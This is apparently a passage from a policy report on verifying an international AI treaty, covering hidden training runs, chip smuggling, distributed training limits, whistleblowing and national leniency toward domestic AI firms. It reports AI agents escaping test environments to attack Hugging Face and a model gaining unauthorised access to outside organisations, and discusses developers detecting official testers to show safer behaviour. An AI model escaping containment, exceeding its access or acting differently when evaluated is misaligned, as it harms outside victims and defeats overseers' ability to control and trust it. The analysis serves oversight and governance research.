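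A government could do much better than Epoch AI, since it can demand sales records and enter buildings. Satellite images would still help it check what it was told. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent layer of evidence because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. But Epoch AI warns on its website, quoted in 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it, since AI companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret. A hidden run could therefore take place in a known data centre, where only records of chip use would reveal it.

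### How many chips could go missing

Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips can disappear. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

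Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with allegations in indictments and investigative journalism that chips had left legal supply chains. These chips added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

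For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who had arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000. The final estimate is a weighted average that relies more on the allegations, because some of them include exact quantities.

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, although they are not fully independent because some cases appear in both. The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed that it was probably about a quarter but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

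These figures measure evasion of American export controls, so they can't show how often a state would cheat on a treaty. China had not promised to keep the chips out, and it is legal to sell them there, so dealers could advertise and journalists could count them. A member hiding chips from a regime couldn't rely on an open market, and inspectors would work on its territory. But it could use its own customs service, police and power companies to help hide them. It could also bring the chips together, whereas the smuggled ones went to many buyers. A single project with all 660,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

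In a supplement to Plan A about covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates how much compute China could hide from a treaty. A competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal would hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) when the deal began, without the United States having obtained unambiguous evidence of it. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would lead investigators to most of the others, so the two governments could find about 98.5%.

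This estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 3% of the world total, is above the whole range, but it covers a period when no joint system for tracking chips existed. It seems reasonable to treat 1.4% as what a good regime might miss and to expect a mediocre one to miss more.

A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. In the scenario, there are about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. If 0.1% were hidden, that would be 200,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks. If 1.4% were hidden, it would be 2.8 million.

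### Does one per cent matter?

A project that size could break the rules, but people disagree about whether it would endanger anyone. The AI Futures Project thinks it would not for a long time. In one branch of its scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while developers elsewhere devote about 100 million to AI research. The group's *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

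The calculation depends heavily on how much progress comes from compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the covert project in the scenario would need 200 years to do what the others do in one. An estimate of little more than a decade must assume that the project benefits greatly from better methods, including those others publish.

Hidden training runs are a worry mainly because training methods keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2×10^24 after four years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train it in less than four days. Plan A makes this easier in one respect, because its rules on openness would give a covert project most of the world's new ideas. The plan is meant to compensate by steering companies towards improvements that a hidden project couldn't copy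 because they depend on using more chips.

MIRI would restrict the research itself, but that may be even harder to police than training. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable only help at large scale, so researchers who want to reach the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

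The danger of a covert project also depends on whether declared AI systems keep improving. Under Plan A, they improve for several years, so a covert project would have to catch up with competitors that have far more compute. Under a complete halt, the declared systems would stay where they were, and even a slow covert project could eventually overtake them. The same 100,000 hidden chips would therefore be more dangerous under MIRI's agreement than under Plan A, unless the restrictions on research also nearly stopped the covert project.

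Both groups expect the problem to get worse with time. Alexander accepts that if the kind of equipment a university owns could train a dangerous AI, states that don't trust each other could no longer make such a deal work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. A hidden 1% looks tolerable for some years if the rest of the world keeps its lead, but it is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last decades.

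### Many small clusters

A violator could also divide a run among many small sites. MIRI's draft agreement would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unregistered, and would treat chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network. A secret run spread over hundreds of sites would therefore be illegal, but inspectors who found one site would see a permitted number of chips and might believe an innocent explanation.

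When MIRI wrote the draft, it expected slow connections to make such runs impractical. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* examined the problem more closely, using a review of published experiments and a simulator of training over the internet. As a result, MIRI added a limit on memory. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

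The change matters because older chips often have plenty of memory for their speed. Nvidia's A100, for example, has as much memory as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. An unregistered site could have held about 50 A100s under the old definition but can hold 16 under the new one. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one.

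A drawback of this revision is that a university department with 30 old chips would now have to register them. But MIRI found the gap within months of publishing a draft that it had written carefully and meant to be strict, so a regime should expect to revise its definitions as well as its thresholds.

### Six ways to check

If a site is too small for satellites to find and its chips never entered the records, the regime depends mostly on people to detect it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that they consider largely independent. Three rely on equipment and three on people.

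| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, or work only with permission | Needs research; members may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data that passes between chips | Needs research; the best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers |
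| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepts and hacking | In use, but other states can't easily check the results |

Taps and sensors can't observe a site where nobody has installed them, so the technical layers counter hidden runs mainly by preventing them. For example, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory with cameras and identification marks that are hard to forge, or servers could stop working unless a declared site renewed their permission. These measures would help most with future chips. Precise monitoring might also require a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024. Baker and colleagues think skilled violators could probably get around all three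 technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Satellite images don't count as a layer in this scheme because a determined state could evade them. They are still useful, since hiding a building from satellites usually requires more contractors, any of whom might talk.

The number of people who know about a run makes a large difference. Suppose that each has a 0.5% chance per year of giving the regime credible evidence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is:

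1 − 0.995^(number of people)

This comes to 78% for a project of 300 people and 22% for one of 50. If the individual chance is only 0.05%, the figures fall to 14% and about 2%. Nobody knows the true rate, and people in a secret project would not be a random sample. The government would choose loyal staff and watch them.

A regime can try to make whistleblowing more common. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to somebody in a police state. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government can't easily silence them. All of these measures work best at companies the regime already knows about, and inspectors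 can't meet a project's employees if they don't know the project exists.

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. They are less useful if staff can lie convincingly. Polygraph tests are unreliable for screening staff, though Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Plan A relies partly on better lie detectors to establish that no covert project exists by 2040. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing such detectors because governments could abuse them.

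Intelligence agencies can search without the suspect's permission, and Scher and Thiergart judge that human sources could help within a year. But Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because only their chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Even a programme with a very large physical footprint can stay hidden for many years. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to administer the treaty as one of its three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain.

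At about the same time, the Soviet leadership expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines, to develop weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak. Much of the work took place in institutes that also did real civilian research, and many employees knew only about their own part.

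Other governments had suspicions early on. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a major city, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found this plausible, and the dispute continued through the 1980s. The accident had alerted other governments, but it led to nothing close to a finding of non-compliance.

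The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to Paris. He described a programme much larger than Western agencies had believed. The American and British governments protested privately in 1990, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts continued to deny everything. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the programme had existed. Later that year Ken Alibek, formerly the second most senior official at Biopreparat, moved to the United States and supplied much more detail.

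No insider gave a detailed account of Biopreparat until more than 14 years after the treaty entered into force, even though tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. If staff at a secret AI project were equally unlikely to talk, a team of 300 would almost certainly keep its secret for the few months it needed. AI staff would probably be more likely to talk, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad and no international body offered them rewards or protection. An AI regime could offer rewards and protection, but a closed state could still stop its researchers from travelling.

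The Soviet Union never complied with the treaty, so it was not backsliding in the sense used here. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. The experts never got into the main military laboratories, so other members couldn't confirm that all the work had stopped.

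## Lax enforcement against domestic firms

Detecting a breach, such as a hidden training run, changes little unless someone acts against the company responsible. All three proposed designs leave that largely to the company's own government. A member could have a well-staffed regulator, strict licences and accurate reports, and still fail to act when its own developers break the rules. The evidence on how this might happen comes from governments' incentives, from the first months of enforcement under two existing AI laws, and from international rules on bribery, car emissions and ozone-depleting gases.

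### Why a government might spare its own firms

A government that punishes a domestic developer bears some of the harm itself. A fine may not matter much, but an order to withdraw a model disrupts every business that has built products on it. The developer may cut jobs or move them abroad, and the treasury loses tax revenue. If the armed forces use the same model to analyse intelligence or defend their networks, the defence ministry will probably oppose the order.

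Leniency toward domestic firms can seem responsible to a government that fears losing a race. Suppose a minister believes that the country's best developer is six months ahead of its foreign rivals. Suspending its work for three months would give up half of that lead, and the minister may doubt that other governments would ever suspend their own developers. If every government reasons this way, each will be lenient with its own firms because it expects the others to be lenient with theirs.

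The benefits of leniency stay mostly at home, while other countries share the danger from an unsafe model. This gives a government its own reason to be lenient, whereas in capture, firms sway the regulator's decisions. A government might spare a developer that never asked for help, so tighter lobbying rules wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

### What leniency looks like

Suppose a developer releases a model without running the safety tests its licence requires. The government's most discreet way to avoid enforcing the rule is never to open a case, which would leave other members with no decision to object to. Officials might call the matter a query, accept a reassuring letter from the developer and file it.

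The regulator might instead open a case and take four years to finish it. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, and some of the staff who knew about the missing tests will have left. A regulator acting in good faith could also take that long, because AI cases are technical and companies contest them.

A regulator can end a case faster by settling without findings, so that the company pays and promises to improve but admits nothing. This may be the best result the regulator can get with weak evidence, but other members cannot tell whether anyone broke the rules. If the regulator instead imposes a fine smaller than the gain from the breach, everyone learns that the company broke the rules and still profited.

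A member can also punish foreign firms for conduct it tolerates in domestic firms. This is hard to criticise case by case, since the foreign firms may well be guilty. Critics can show the unfairness only by comparing the punished firms with the domestic firms that the regulator left alone.

### Ordinary discretion

No prosecutor pursues every breach, and an AI regulator that tried to would waste much of its time on trivial ones. If a developer reports an incident a day late, admits it and fixes the cause, a warning is probably enough. Regulators normally consider how serious a breach is, how good the evidence is, whether the company came forward, and what else their staff could be doing.

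A regulator that goes easy on a domestic company is using ordinary discretion if it would have treated a foreign company the same way. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the regulator published its enforcement policy before the case arose and recorded reasons that fit the policy. A policy of warning all first offenders, for example, is lenient but even-handed. Jobs, exports and the race with a rival country are not legitimate reasons for leniency under a treaty meant to stop members from putting them first.

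National security claims are harder to judge. A government may sincerely believe that a prosecution would expose military secrets, or it may say so to protect an export contract. A regime could let members cite national security but require them to explain the case in confidence to a small panel.

### When a penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

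chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

New York's RAISE Act shows how much the size of a fine matters. The act places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its amended version cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

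The maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.37 million a day, and larger developers earn it back much sooner.

| Annual revenue | Time to take in $1 million | $3 million | $10 million (the original first fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days | 7.3 days |
| $5 billion | 1.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 17.5 hours |
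| $50 billion | 11 minutes | 32 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue.

Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million would make an extra $5 million by breaking a rule. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain. A $10 million fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 50%, and a $15 million fine (3% of revenue) would if the chance were above a third. Delay weakens all of these fines. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine paid five years later costs it only 62% as much as one paid immediately.

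Raising the maximum fine won't help much if the government is unwilling to impose it. If a domestic firm faces a 2% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to outweigh a $5 million gain from breaking the rules. For a foreign firm facing a 50% chance, any fine above $10 million would be enough. Other members who read the statute would see the same maximum for both firms.

The condition leaves out several things that companies care about. A public finding can drive away a developer's customers or help people who sue it, and a court order may be far more expensive than a fine. A prosecutor may be able to count several violations in one episode. The gain from breaking a disclosure law is often small, since publishing a safety document costs little. A fine of $1 million could be enough to make a developer publish on time, but probably not to make it reveal an incident that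 would lose it a large contract.

New York made the cuts before the law took effect, so the stricter rules were never in force. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the state attorney general can enforce some of the duties it imposes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Having two enforcers makes it somewhat harder for one official to quietly drop a case.

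### California's first year

California's SB 53 has a similar maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce it, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes, so no one else can bring a case if the attorney general decides not to.

Within six weeks of the law taking effect in January, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own published safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation and the response of the attorney general's office, which said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them clear, according to Fortune. The Midas Project's founder pointed out that the law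 requires very little, since a company chooses its own safety plan and then has to be honest about following it.

California acted more visibly after July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month he subpoenaed OpenAI, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

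California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The new act may still play a part, because California's unfair competition law can also reach breaches of other statutes. But the state led its most important AI case with older, broader laws, and it does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The older laws let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which could cost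 the company much more than $1 million, so the state isn't necessarily being lenient.

The suit is good evidence that governments don't always protect local firms. California sued OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, about four months after the attack. However, Bonta, as a state attorney general, doesn't conduct foreign policy or command an army, so he had fewer reasons to hold back than a national government would. His case also had an identifiable victim and a great deal of publicity. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had neither, and has led to no announced penalty.

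### The EU's first four months

The AI Office has had its powers over general-purpose models since August. According to the European Commission's AI Act help site, the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with developers how they assess and reduce risk, and may use its formal powers if these talks are not sufficient. This looks like ordinary discretion, because the office announced the policy in advance and applies it to every provider, but a regulator could also let such talks continue indefinitely.

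So far the office has moved on from them fairly quickly. Later that month, it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Including European companies made it harder to accuse the office of singling out foreigners. The office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler reports, so it doesn't have to rely only on what companies choose to tell it.

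The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms the requests. The office wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Independent scientists who advise the office had contributed questions.

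These are still only questions, and the office doesn't appear to have fined anyone. Four months is too short to call that lax. It is also unclear what the law covers, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption includes testing unreleased models. If the Commission accepted that argument, it should accept it for everyone. Granting the exemption to a European developer next year after refusing it to an American one would be selective enforcement, even though the Commission could cite the text for each decision.

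Outside groups want the office to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that asks EU leaders to follow up the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. That would require more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

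The EU's record provides little evidence about whether governments spare domestic firms, because most developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese. Older regimes provide better evidence, since many of their members had large national companies to protect.

### Bribery: cases that governments stopped

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires its members to make it a crime for companies to bribe foreign officials. It resembles an AI regime because each government has to prosecute its own companies for conduct that brings contracts home and does its harm elsewhere. To counter the temptation to be lenient, Article 5 forbids members from letting "considerations of national economic interest," relations with another state, or the identity of the accused influence investigations or prosecutions. Members review one another through a Working Group on Bribery.

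In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating payments linked to arms sales by BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, to Saudi Arabia. Saudi representatives threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism and to abandon a planned purchase of Typhoon fighter aircraft. On 14 December 2006 the office dropped the investigation. The government said it had acted to protect national security and had given no weight to commercial interests.

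Campaigners challenged the decision in court. The High Court ruled it unlawful in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling that July. The Working Group had sent examiners back to Britain, which had not yet convicted anyone of foreign bribery. In October 2008 it published a sharply critical report and warned that, without a better law, other countries' businesses might start to scrutinise British companies more closely. Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010.

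American prosecutors opened their own investigation of BAE in 2007. In 2010 the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the US government, including about its programme to prevent bribery, and paid $400 million. In Britain, it agreed to pay £30 million over poor accounting records for a radar sale to Tanzania. Neither settlement included a conviction for bribery, so no court established whether BAE had bribed Saudi officials.

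Peer pressure seems to have helped change Britain's law, though it couldn't revive the case. Britain had barely enforced the convention before 2006, so it had little enforcement to cut back. The United States is a better example of decline, because it had long been the most active enforcer.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery investigations for 180 days unless the attorney general approved an exception. He argued that enforcement disadvantaged American companies against foreign competitors. New guidelines in June ended the pause, but told prosecutors to consider whether bribery had deprived identifiable American companies of fair competition. The guidelines also said that prosecutors should not select cases by nationality. Even so, they give prosecutors more reason to pursue a foreign company that used bribery to beat an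 American rival than an American company that did the same to a foreign one.

The United States stayed in the convention and did not admit breaking it, so the pause comes close to backsliding as defined here. It was unusually easy to detect because the president ordered it publicly. A government that wanted to avoid criticism could have achieved much the same result by moving prosecutors to other work.

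Other members were already enforcing less. In its *Exporting Corruption* series, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International rates countries by the number and weight of their cases, adjusted for their share of world exports.

| Edition | Countries with active enforcement |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 7: Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the UK and the US |
| 2020 | 4: Israel, Switzerland, the UK and the US |
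| 2022 | 2: Switzerland and the US |

Of the 47 countries covered in the 2022 edition, only two actively enforced the ban, down from seven four years earlier and even before the American pause. That fall is too steep to be explained mainly by companies bribing less, though the ratings count cases, and the pandemic could have reduced those by slowing the courts. In March 2025, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint task force on international corruption, but they can bring cases only where they have jurisdiction, and they often need records that another government holds.

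### Diesel cars: tests on the open road

Outsiders can obtain evidence without a government's help, as the case of European diesel cars shows. Under EU rules, a carmaker can sell a model in every member state once one national authority has approved it. Germany's motor transport authority approved many of Volkswagen's diesel models after they passed the official laboratory test. But Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test and turned the emission controls down at other times.

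In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid less than $100,000 for the work. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could comply and that the equipment wasn't just giving high readings.

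After the results appeared in May 2014, California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency ran their own tests. Volkswagen offered innocent explanations for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models. About 11 million cars had the software, some 8.5 million of them in Europe and roughly half a million in the United States.

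Volkswagen faced much larger penalties in the United States than in Germany, its home country. In the United States, it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on compensation, repairs and environmental projects, then paid another $4.3 billion in penalties. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. Of that, €995 million recovered the company's estimated economic gain, and only €5 million, the legal maximum, was punishment.

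In December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against seven countries, including Germany, Spain and the UK, for failing to penalise Volkswagen or to have proper penalties in law. Governments were much more willing to see faults in other countries' cars than in their own. Germany accused Fiat of using illegal software, and the Italian government defended the company. Either government might have been right about Fiat, but nationality very likely influenced their positions.

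By 2011 the Commission's own research centre had found that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory, but no European authority pursued the reason hard enough to find Volkswagen's software. That slow reaction is stronger evidence of leniency than Germany's approval of the cars. The approvals don't prove that Germany went easy on Volkswagen, because its authority ran the test that the law prescribed and the cars passed.

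### CFC-11: measurements of the air

Governments had even less control over the evidence left by CFC-11, a banned gas. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required all members to end production by 2010. Members report their own production, and by then they were reporting almost none.

CFC-11 takes decades to break down and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can estimate total emissions from air sampled at remote stations. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that its concentration had fallen about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. After allowing for changes in air circulation, they calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old foam should have been shrinking, so somebody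 was probably making the gas again. Differences in its concentration between the hemispheres, and other gases in the same air, suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan that receive air from the mainland to find the source more precisely. They compared each rise in the readings with the path the wind had taken. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The stations covered too little of the world to locate the rest.

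Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, visited Chinese foam makers, many of whom said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government increased inspections and acted against illegal producers. By 2019, global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

Nobody has shown that the national government knew of the production before 2018. Local officials may have ignored it, or factories may have hidden it from them. The measurements were still useful because they gave the government a reason to act whether it had been negligent or complicit. They also let outsiders confirm the result without entering a factory.

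### Evidence outside the state's control

British officials could end the Saudi investigation because they held much of the evidence and decided who could pursue the case. The American authorities could act against BAE only because the company also had legal obligations to them. By contrast, car exhaust and CFC-11 reached places where foreign scientists could measure them, so the home government could not withdraw the readings.

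Researchers in another country can test a released AI model by buying access, or by downloading it if the developer publishes it. They can check whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon or can break into a simulated network. If the developer's licence describes the model as blocking such requests and the researchers get around the safeguards in an afternoon, other members can reasonably ask why the regulator hasn't acted.

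The diesel case also suggests how a developer might cheat. The developer could recognise an official tester's account and provide a more cautious model, or offer foreigners a safer version than the one it sells at home. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts in several countries and vary their questions, as the West Virginia researchers varied their routes. They would also need legal protection, because a company's terms of use might let it close their accounts for testing its models. Testers would have to be competent and independent too. The AI Office has examined this problem in a workshop report on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

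Testing released models provides no evidence about models that a company keeps to itself. The July attack came from experimental models that the public couldn't use. According to the complaint by the California Department of Justice, OpenAI said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Victims abroad could therefore be a source of evidence, and a regime could let them report directly to an international body instead of to the developer's government. But this evidence would emerge only after something had gone wrong, and it would miss a dangerous model that never acted outside the company's own systems.

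Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan, as the Midas Project did, but a member could weaken this check by letting companies write vaguer plans. Foreign regulators may be a more robust check. An American developer that sells in Europe has to answer to the AI Office whatever the US government's position, much as Volkswagen had to answer to California's regulators. This works as long as the foreign market is too valuable to leave and the developer's government doesn't retaliate on its behalf.

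### Too few firms to compare

The obvious way to prove favouritism is to compare how a regulator treats domestic and foreign firms. Most countries with any frontier developers have only two or three, and the comparison then shows very little. Suppose a regulator supervises three domestic developers and ten foreign ones, and opens three cases, all against foreigners. If it had chosen the three companies at random, the chance of this result would be:

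(10 ÷ 13) × (9 ÷ 12) × (8 ÷ 11) ≈ 42%

With ten times as many companies and cases in the same proportions, the chance would be about one in 9,000, and favouritism would be a serious possibility. A critic would still have to rule out that the foreign firms had behaved worse.

Frontier developers are also hard to compare because one may sell mostly to businesses while another publishes its models for anyone to download. The AI Office sent its questions about escaped models to two American companies, but both had reported serious incidents, so the choice would have been sensible even if European developers had been just as large.

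Other members would learn more by reading the file on each serious breach, including breaches that never became cases. They could ask the regulator to publish a scale of penalties in advance, then check whether each decision followed it and, if not, who had asked for the exception. With only three domestic developers, foreign reviewers could read every file in a week or two. A member that wanted to protect a company would have to leave its reason out of the file, and some of its own officials would know about the omission.

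## Which forms can be detected, and how soon

When a regulator quietly drops a case against a domestic developer, some of its officials know why, but other members of the regime may never hear of it. If they do, there are still three questions: whether they can see a sign that something is wrong, whether they can show that it is a breach, and whether the regime will declare it one. No AI regime has ever had to answer these questions, so the evidence comes from research on verification, international reviews of aviation safety and money-laundering controls, and calculations with assumed figures.

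### Sign, proof and finding

A breach that is noticed quickly can still take years to prove or to rule on. Other governments heard of the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk within about a year but took more than a decade to prove the cause. The early removal of Hungary's data protection commissioner was obvious at once and easy to prove, but the court took more than two years to rule that it was a breach.

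Whether a regime rules that a member has backslid depends on who decides. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body could withdraw a member's certificate. MIRI proposes a two-member Executive Council, on which the accused could be one of the judges. Under Plan A, each side would have to act on its own opinion of the other.

Even an established regime escalates slowly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, works with regional bodies that review their own members. One of them, the Council of Europe's MONEYVAL, starts special compliance procedures if moderate or major shortcomings remain in core areas three years after a member's review, according to FATF (2025). FATF also publishes a "grey list" of jurisdictions that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. Bulgaria made its promise in October 2023, and in June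 2026 FATF provisionally decided that Bulgaria had done most of the promised work and that experts should visit to check.

### The five forms compared

The delays in this table are rough judgements based on the cases from other regimes and on what the AI proposals would let members see.

| Form | Trace | Who holds it | Delay before others see a sign | Common innocent explanation | Ease of proof |
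|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed-out regulator | Vacant posts, frozen budget, early dismissals | Mostly public | Months to a year | Engineers are hard to hire | Hard, unless the treaty sets a minimum or a fixed term |
| Captured licensing | Waivers and weak tests in licence files | Regulator and developer | Years, often until an accident | Officials made a reasonable judgement | Hard; needs many files |
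| Weakened compute reports | Missing, vague or inconsistent figures | Data centre owners and developers | Weeks if a report is missing, years if it is false | Estimation errors, broken meters | Easy if missing, hard if false |
| Hidden training run | Chip sales, power use, staff | The project and its suppliers | Months to more than a decade | An ordinary data centre | Fairly easy once inspectors have the site's records |
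| Lax enforcement | Breaches with no case or a tiny penalty | Regulator, victims, foreign testers | A year or more | Weak evidence, ordinary discretion | Hard, unless the government admits its reason |

A hollowed-out regulator is usually easy to detect but hard to classify as a breach. Hidden runs are usually harder to detect, though once someone has shown that one took place, it is plainly a breach. There are important exceptions in both cases.

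Hollowing out a regulator is hard to call a breach mainly when the treaty's staffing requirement is vague. A government with six engineers can argue that it has "adequate" staff, but if the treaty requires at least 30 engineers with two years' experience of training large models, that government is in breach whatever its motives. Hollowing out can also be hard to see, for example when civil servants with no technical background replace engineers one for one.

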